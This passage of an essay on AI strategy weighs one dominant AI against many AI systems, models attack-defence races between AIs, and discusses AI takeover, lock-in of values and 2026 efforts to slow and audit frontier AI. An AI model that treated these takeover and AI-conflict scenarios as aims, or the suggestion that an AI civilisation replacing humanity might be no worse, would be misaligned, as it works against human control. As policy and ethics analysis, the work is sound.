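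The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that ruthless people would be the most willing to do what it takes to lead an organisation with ultimate power. Such an organisation would also be an obvious target for hackers and extortionists, and fewer outsiders would test its AI systems for deception. The essay adds that past concentrations of power tended towards totalitarianism, but this evidence comes from states that still had rivals, since nobody has ever ruled the whole world.

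The most immediate danger is that an attempt to create a singleton could start the war it is supposed to prevent. In the bargaining model, a declining power attacks if its rival is about to become much stronger. A project that openly aims to control the world gives every nuclear power this motive at once, whereas an agreement they all negotiate while still roughly equal does not.

### Many partly aligned systems or one gamble

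Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether people should then prefer one system that defeats all the others or a large population of systems. The single system would have a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share them, and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do in alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the population, but warn that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AI systems.

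Whether numbers help depends on whether people need one friend or cannot afford one enemy:

| Number of systems | At least one is aligned, if each has a 10% chance | All are aligned, if each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

If a few aligned systems can protect everybody, the middle column applies and a large population is much safer. In a vulnerable world, where a single hostile system could destroy everybody, the right-hand column applies and each additional system increases the danger, even if most of them are benign.

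Both columns also assume that the systems fail independently, but developers use similar methods and learn from each other's models, and existing language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. If one flaw in a shared method decides the outcome for every system, either all 50 are aligned or none is. Having 50 systems would then carry the same risk of misalignment as having one, plus the risk of war.

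A rough formula shows how these worries combine. Let k be the probability that all systems share one fate, d the probability that an aligned minority could protect people, and w the probability of a ruinous war. With a large population, humanity's chance is

(1 − w)·(0.1·k + d·(1 − k))

If d is 0.3 and w is 0.2, humanity's chance is 24 per cent with fully independent systems and 8 per cent with systems that share one fate. The population is better than the single gamble as long as k is below about 0.88. But if d is only 0.1, humanity's chance is 8 per cent whatever k is. The argument can therefore still hold when a good deal of failure is shared, but it fails if the minority cannot defend itself.

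The argument also weakens as engineers get better at alignment. If a single system had a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, a population with a 20 per cent risk of war would be worse than the single system, even if aligned systems could always protect people in peacetime.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model of attack and defence gives reasons to doubt that a minority would survive. The leading system prepares an attack as soon as it can, and the next one prepares a defence. The leader ends up alone if

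attack time < lag + defence time

The time an AI needs to become powerful cancels out, because both systems go through it. If the second system is 60 days behind and needs three days to build its defence, it survives only if an attack takes more than 63 days to prepare. In one of their illustrations, a forecaster who expects the second system to lag by months, but attacks and defences to take only days, should put the probability of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. The populated world they prefer would then be unlikely to arise.

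Their simple model has only two systems and one round, and it rules out bargaining. It also leaves out third parties, whose retaliation an attacker may fear. But the leader would not be the only threat to the aligned tenth, because the other nine-tenths could combine against it, especially if verifiable promises let them trust each other. Shortening the lag, or giving followers good defences before they catch up, would strengthen the case for many systems more than adding systems would.

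### Carlsmith's dilemma

Good defences protect people from conquest, but they do not stop actors with harsher values from growing faster. An agent that wants only power and growth has no reason to accept limits on either, so others would have to stop it. They could forbid anyone to create such agents, or limit reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military strength.

Carlsmith finds the prospect of a central enforcer frightening, and compares it to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. The enforcer would have to recognise dangerous agents early, survive conflicts among its own members and avoid corrupting its own values, without ending learning and exploration. People who call for more control tend to imagine the best version of it, but they might get a tyranny, or something like a medieval guild that does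 poor work and keeps everyone else out.

How strong the enforcer has to be depends partly on how soon it acts. It could easily stop an expander with a millionth of the world's resources, but noticing one that small would require close surveillance of the whole world. If the enforcer waits until the expander has a fifth of all resources, it needs much less surveillance but an army as strong as a great power's, and a tyrant could use either the surveillance or the army.

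Members can reduce the danger by supplying most of the force themselves. Suppose that four powers each have 22.5 per cent of all military strength and an enforcer has 10 per cent. If one power breaks the rules, the enforcer and the other three together have 77.5 per cent. If the enforcer rebels, the four powers have nine times its strength. This arrangement protects against any single traitor, but three powers acting together would win with 67.5 per cent. It also relies on members to fight for a rule even when each would rather leave the fighting to the rest.

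Carlsmith concludes that, despite the risks, the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on agents that seek power for its own sake. Such restraint could also be a handicap against aliens who had never practised it, but he guesses that life is too rare for this to matter.

### Arrangements short of a world government

Between a world state and complete independence there are many possible arrangements. Typical versions of four of them would work as follows:

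| Arrangement | What it forbids | Who enforces it | How members leave | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal treaty** | Certain weapons and unapproved expansion | Joint inspectors or jointly built machines | Only with the others' consent | All members agree |
| **Overlapping centres of power** | Important decisions by any one body alone | Several bodies that can block each other | Several bodies consent | Large majorities in each body |
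| **Coalition of states** | Whatever its members have agreed to give up | Members, through sanctions or force | After a period of notice | Members vote, and changes bind those who accept them |
| **Decentralised technical safeguards** | Actions for which a machine lacks permission | Whoever owns and checks the machines | They build machines without the safeguards | Users adopt a new version |

For the last row, *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, an operating system core that lets each part of a computer use only what it has explicit permission to use. Its designers proved mathematically that the parts stay separate, so a hacker who breaks into one does not gain access to the rest. The essay also expresses the hope that personal AI assistants will find, negotiate and enforce agreements among large numbers of people, letting them escape multipolar traps without a central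 broker.

A ban on unilateral claims in space is a hard test for all four, because a single violation could be permanent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids states from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies. But it created no inspection body, any member can leave with a year's notice, and amendments bind only the members that accept them. No state has openly broken the ban on claims, though none could yet have gained much by doing so.

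Large settlement projects would be easy to see, since they might involve collectors around the sun, but small ones might be hard to detect. A one-kilogram probe travelling at half the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in 12 minutes. Ignoring losses and fuel for braking, a country with 1 per cent of the world's energy could supply this in about 20 hours. If a probe this light could build an industrial base on arrival, a ban would have to cover dozens of countries and perhaps some companies.

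Under a minimal treaty, inspectors would monitor every machine able to launch such a probe. They would have to act before the launch, because the probe would be hard to catch afterwards. A right to withdraw on a year's notice would defeat the purpose, since a state could give notice while it was still building its launcher. The treaty could require a departing member to dismantle the launcher first. Requiring unanimous consent for amendments would protect weak members from losing their shares in a vote, but it would also let any member that benefited from an unfair initial division block changes to it forever.

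With overlapping centres of power, a launch might need approval from a legislature, a court and an energy authority. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, all three would be corrupt in only about one case in 8,000. In 14 per cent of cases, though, at least one would be corrupt and could block a launch that everyone else wanted. That is probably a good trade-off for an act that cannot be undone. The system is weakest where the limits of each body's authority are unclear. The American constitution had no provision on whether a state could leave the union, and Americans fought a civil war over the question.

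A coalition of states could refuse to recognise any claim to space made without its approval and punish those who made one. The threat would be credible if its members produced more than half of world output. Outsiders would suspect that the members wanted to keep space for themselves, and might hurry to launch before the coalition grew stronger. Reserving a share for every country, including those that had not joined, would give them less reason to hurry. The coalition would still depend on its strongest member, which would have the most to gain by leaving.

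Engineers could build launchers that work only with digital keys held in many countries, and independent observatories could publish every launch they detected. These safeguards would protect against rogue officials and stolen equipment, but not against a government that built its own launcher without the key requirement.

For this case, the minimal treaty seems the most promising basis, provided every capable power joins and gives up the right to leave at will. The other arrangements could restrain the treaty's enforcers, for example by spreading the keys among rivals. This matters because the ships that stop illegal launches could also threaten any city. Deudney argued in *Dark Skies* (2020) that a force that controls the space around the Earth may be able to dominate everyone below.

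### Coordination in 2026

Governments and companies spent much of 2026 discussing the smaller problem of how to slow development of the most advanced AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. According to the statement, the world lacks those tools, and competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

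On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and leaders of rival companies quickly agreed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified several obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition. Antitrust law is another, because a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

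Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November with proposals for a federal law. He wants compulsory risk assessments and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block the training or release of a model, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continued.

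On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Regulators or companies could raise the limit as developers proved their safeguards. The Chinese version of the article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, notes that OpenAI did not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate this differently, which would make the limit very hard for inspectors to enforce.

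Amodei's proposal comes closest of these to binding enforcement, but it would still need an act of Congress. Eleven weeks after his first essay, Axios found no new laws and no real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot.

An American law would also leave out China. Chinese developers have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If the waiting period added two to three months to each generation of American models and Chinese developers did not slow down, they would catch up after two to four generations. The real effect would probably be smaller, since Chinese developers learn partly from American models and some work could continue during the wait. Still, Congress has a reason to hesitate unless China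 accepts something similar. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but the pact is only a proposal so far.

The companies have signed one common document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six companies agreed in the one-page accord to adopt safety policies with several layers of controls and audits. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor and makes a board committee responsible for correcting any faults. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI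 Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism.

The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them. The Federal Trade Commission has more power over the same companies because it can compel testimony and documents in its investigation of possible unfair or deceptive practices. But it enforces existing consumer law and cannot set a common pace.

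The main result between governments is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which agree that the two countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel like this could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not limit what either side may build.

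Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

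The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without a human involved. This is the closest the two governments have come to a rule about what AI may do. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described no inspections or penalties and said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. A foreign observer would also find it very hard to tell whether a person had made a decision or only approved what a machine proposed.

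Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" that day, but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits its rival could secretly break. The measures with legal force were one-sided. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

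## What lock-in would mean for the value of the future

A treaty that permanently banned certain weapons and a dictator who made his religion permanently compulsory would both lock something in. The treaty alarms most people less because it leaves nearly everything else open. Any agreement on AI or space that is strong enough to last will make something permanent, so the negotiators have to decide how much to lock in.

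### What an order could fix

An order can fix who rules, which values people must serve, how they make decisions, or only a few things that nobody may do. Four examples show how much these differ:

| | What nobody can change | What stays open | One way it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator's creed** | The ruler and his beliefs | How best to serve them | The creed is false |
| **Basic rights** | Certain protections for each person | Most laws and ways of life | The list omits a kind of mind that deserves protection |
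| **Democratic amendment** | The procedure for changing the rules | Every other rule | One group copies itself until it has a majority |
| **Weapons ban** | A short list of forbidden technologies | Almost everything else | The ban also covers something valuable |

The same technology would protect all four, because the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe for preserving an institution's goals would work for many different values. A state would need surveillance, backups and machines that reliably serve its goals whether it wanted to stop citizens from printing a forbidden book or stop a president from cancelling an election. Anyone who develops these tools to protect elections also makes them available to a future dictator.

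In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill cares more about which values last than about which ruler or regime does, and he counts a person's method for revising their values as part of those values. By that standard, an ageless president who followed the results of open debate could be less dangerous than a dictator who ruled for ten years but made his values permanent.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes losing humanity's potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, in which humans die out, civilisation collapses for good, or civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. A surviving civilisation could waste most of the future through a mistake that almost everyone approved of, as well as through the tyranny people tend to picture.

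### Why fixing values early looks dangerous

If a world government had made its moral views permanent in 1700, slavery would probably still be legal. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that the wrongness of such arrangements was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. They think we are in a similar position today. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million deaths a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and environmentalists see the destruction of species. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery. If even one of these complaints is right, locking in today's practices would make a moral catastrophe permanent.

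Greater wealth might not correct such mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people, free to do almost anything that does not harm others, on an unspoiled Earth. If total happiness is what matters, this world is far too small, since a settled galaxy could hold billions of times as much. If only conscious experience matters, its people waste resources on knowledge and achievement when they could have produced more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, it would be a disaster for these people to turn themselves into blissful machines. In a similar world, it could be wrong to own digital workers even if they enjoyed their work and never complained. Contented inhabitants might never notice any of these errors.

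In a toy model, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. About one future in 1,000 has a value above 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on every factor has a value of 0.59. If one of those scores drops to 0.1, the value falls to 0.07.

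The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption that the factors multiply. If value were the average of the five scores, the future with one bad score would still be worth 0.74. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying by observing that a life that goes well in every way except for severe depression may be much closer to an ordinary life than to the best one. That is plausible for a person but less clearly true of a civilisation, where a failure in one place need not spoil what happens elsewhere.

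### Whether value is so fragile

Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose may think the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views easygoing, but find it surprisingly hard to state one precisely. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

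An upper limit on value rarely helps. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and its contribution is again roughly proportional to its resources. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, the result depends on how one weighs good against bad. If good and bad have separate limits, a huge civilisation would reach its limit for good things while even a small proportion of bad things kept adding up. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one easygoing version, which subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, and they think it has major problems.

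Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value gives their opponents a reply. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50 per cent chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of the second. So if the common-sense utopia achieved only 1 per cent of the possible value, a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of the best future and a 98 per cent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of that utopia. Anyone who finds this absurd has some reason to think that value is less fragile, even without an alternative formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious. They add that a gamble can have the better expected outcome and still be wrong to take, for instance because it imposes enormous risks on other people.

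### Whether reflection would bring people together

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people probably would not come to agree on what the best future is, even after long reflection. Such agreement would be one way to reach the best future even if it is a narrow target. Most people now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and once everyone has plenty of them, people have to choose between ultimate goals. Reflection could also widen small differences, which the essay compares to two people walking from the same spot in directions 10 degrees apart. They are less than 2 metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

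Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after its president reported a divine revelation. At the time, the US government was trying to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Other moral changes happened because mistreated groups protested and went on strike. Farm animals cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

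The essay's main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people may prefer not to learn them, or may find them too alien to want to act on. If there are none, nothing would lead people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to the same conclusion. Even two people who wanted as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast number that nobody has had. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but many people would want advice only on how to achieve the goals they already have.

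Great wealth might make people more generous, because extra luxuries soon lose their appeal. The evidence for this is weak so far. According to Forethought, billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of the $800 billion their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

These are good reasons not to expect nearly everyone to agree on one best future. They count less against the more modest hope that reflection would remove the worst errors. Someone who mistreats animals because he believes they feel nothing could change his behaviour after learning that they do feel, without adopting anyone else's ultimate goals.

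### Trade between moral views

People who never agree could still bargain. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raises the possibility of a compromise between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want radically different successors.

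Forethought considers such trade the most likely route to a future at least half as good as the best feasible one. This possibility helped to raise MacAskill's estimate of how much of its potential value the future would achieve on average if humanity survived. His estimate was less than 1 per cent in 2022 and is now 5 to 10 per cent.

Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that each want every galaxy for their own kind of happy mind have little to exchange, even though their values look similar. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, for example, they can create minds that have both. But if each group's ideal is very specific, a mixture may be worth little to either.

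Other obstacles come from politics. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them holds the right moral view, and then nobody will bargain for it. A majority might ban something that it mildly dislikes but a minority values above all else. Timing matters too, because people who would settle for a comfortable life today may want as many galaxies as possible once they are immensely rich.

Threats can leave people worse off than if nobody had bargained. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. If a unit of resources spent on causing harm does 20 times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, then using 5 per cent of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel the good from the other 95 per cent. The binding contracts that would let strangers trust each other could also make threats credible. By its own account,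 the essay is not based on close study of threats, but even rare ones could destroy most of the value that trade creates.

### Keeping the future open

A society that makes nothing permanent because it doubts its present values has no lasting protection against takeover by a group that wants permanent power. Such a group need not be malicious. Democrats and fascists who fear that the other side will one day take over both have a reason to make their own system permanent.

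In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill calls the resulting problem the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) quotes the passage and disputes the remedy.

Ord's answer to the problem is to lock in only a commitment to minimise lock-in. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it on a large scale. The second stage is called the long reflection. MacAskill suggests it could be worth spending many centuries on this before settling the stars. The reasoning, as Stein explains in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, is that later generations will probably have greater insight than people do now.

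A rule against lock-in would be hard to apply. Nobody can recall probes launched to distant galaxies, but if nobody launches them, the expansion of space will eventually put those galaxies out of reach. Creating a new kind of mind may also be irreversible, if destroying it would be murder. If the rule is permanent, nobody can correct any mistakes in it, but if it can be repealed, anyone who wants permanent power only needs to get it repealed first.

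The long reflection may also come too late. People may need very capable AI to protect themselves from catastrophe, and its builders would have to give it some values before the reflection began.

Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has had much influence on values so far. He also fears that any power strong enough to organise a long reflection, and to limit competition between nations while it lasted, could impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition. His objection is strongest against a single guardian that both enforces peace and runs the debate. Giving these jobs to separate bodies would reduce the danger, but the body with the weapons could still ignore the debate's outcome.

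In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) now prefers the broader idea of "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful procedures for major decisions. The long reflection is one possible version. He also lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. A weapons ban that lapsed after 50 years unless the parties renewed it would limit the damage from a mistake, but opponents would know how long they had to wait.

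### Deciding now or waiting

Suppose that a government can make its values permanent today and is 60 per cent confident that they are right. After a period of reflection its confidence would be 90 per cent. In the meantime, there is a probability r that someone else captures the state and imposes the wrong values for good. Let a future with the right values be worth 1 and any other future 0. Deciding now is then worth 0.6, and waiting is better if

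0.9·(1 − r) > 0.6

which holds as long as r is below one third.

The risk of capture accumulates over time. With a constant hazard rate, the total risk stays below one third only while the annual rate multiplied by the number of years is below about 0.41. If capture were as likely each year as the fall of one of Arbesman's empires, about 1 in 220, the government could reflect for only 89 years before exceeding that limit. To reflect for 1,000 years, it would have to make capture 11 times less likely each year. AI could shorten the time needed for reflection, since Forethought expects each person to be able to run billions of simulated reflections, but it could also help someone seize power sooner.

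Other assumptions change the limit as well:

| Change to the example | Waiting is better if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| A captured future is worth 0.3 | 50% |
| A captured future is worth −0.3, so it is worse than extinction | 25% |
| Waiting loses 5% of the resources within reach | 30% |
| Today's values have only a 20% chance of being right | 78% |

The last row may be the most realistic, because confidence is a poor guide to who is right when people disagree. If five powers hold mutually incompatible values and each is 60 per cent confident in its own, at most one of them is right, so their average chance of being right is at most 20 per cent.

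The model leaves out the choice to fix some things and not others, though a government could ban a dangerous weapon now and leave its ultimate goals open. The model also assumes that reflection makes the government more accurate as well as more confident, and that it will act on what it learns. It includes only one decision-maker. If several powers could impose their values, whichever one waited would risk losing to the rest, so all of them might hurry even if each would prefer that everyone waited.

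### Whether all influence washes out

None of these choices would matter in the long run if later events were bound to undo them. The wash-out objection is that actions today make no predictable difference to the value of the far future, except perhaps by preventing extinction.

A simple example shows when this would be true. Suppose that the world is in either a good state or a bad one, and has a 10 per cent chance of switching each century. Starting in the good state rather than the bad one raises the probability of being in the good state n centuries later by 0.8ⁿ. That is 11 percentage points after ten centuries and about one after twenty. But if the chance of switching halves every century, the difference never falls below about 65 points. The objection therefore depends on change continuing at roughly its past rate.

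MacAskill replies that the main causes of past change, such as death and new technology, may soon weaken. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which spins unpredictably but always leaves the ball in one slot. Hanson is less convinced because firms, cities and nations can outlast any person, yet their values often change anyway. These examples show that a long life alone does not keep values stable, but human organisations have never been able to restore their members from backups.

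In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. If none did, he thinks the odds are about even that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were one half, the region would have only a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Preventing human extinction would therefore mainly affect who lived here, and its value would depend on whether humans would do better than their replacements.

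The same reasoning applies to a takeover by AI, which would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would make the far future worse is already predicting that one civilisation would be less valuable than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept that prediction while ruling out a similar one about American or Chinese dominance. This is a good argument against treating all such forecasts as impossible, though a forecast about two very different kinds of mind is still easier to defend than one about two human governments.

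Whether influence on the future can last matters a great deal. In MacAskill's example, the chance of survival is 80 per cent, and the future, given survival, is 10 per cent as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, given survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, 36 times as much. If influence has no lasting effect, however, nobody can deliberately obtain any of that 72 per cent. MacAskill regards doubts about whether such work can succeed as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that improving the future is about as important as ensuring survival.

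He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, the variance is 0.25. A one-in-three chance that this century settles the outcome completely would reduce the expected variance by a third. So would a guaranteed shift in the odds this century from even to about 79 to 21, in either direction. His estimate could therefore hold even if nothing becomes completely fixed this century.

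MacAskill bases the figure on three judgements and gives no calculation. He thinks that AGI will probably arrive this century, that it is more likely than not to bring explosive growth, and that people in power will try to entrench themselves, as they often have before. He cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, who gave AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of his essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. Someone who doubts any of the three judgements should expect a smaller fall in variance. Variance could also fall without anyone being in control, since an accident could settle the future in a way that nobody could have predicted or steered.

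One reader of the summary asked what would happen if several undying institutions held conflicting values. They might fight until one eliminated the others, or natural selection might determine which of them spread. MacAskill's case for stability depends on one power coming to dominate or territory becoming very easy to defend. If neither happens, the reader's objection is strong. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years even if one power dominated the Earth, but a billion years is still far longer than the wash-out objection allows.
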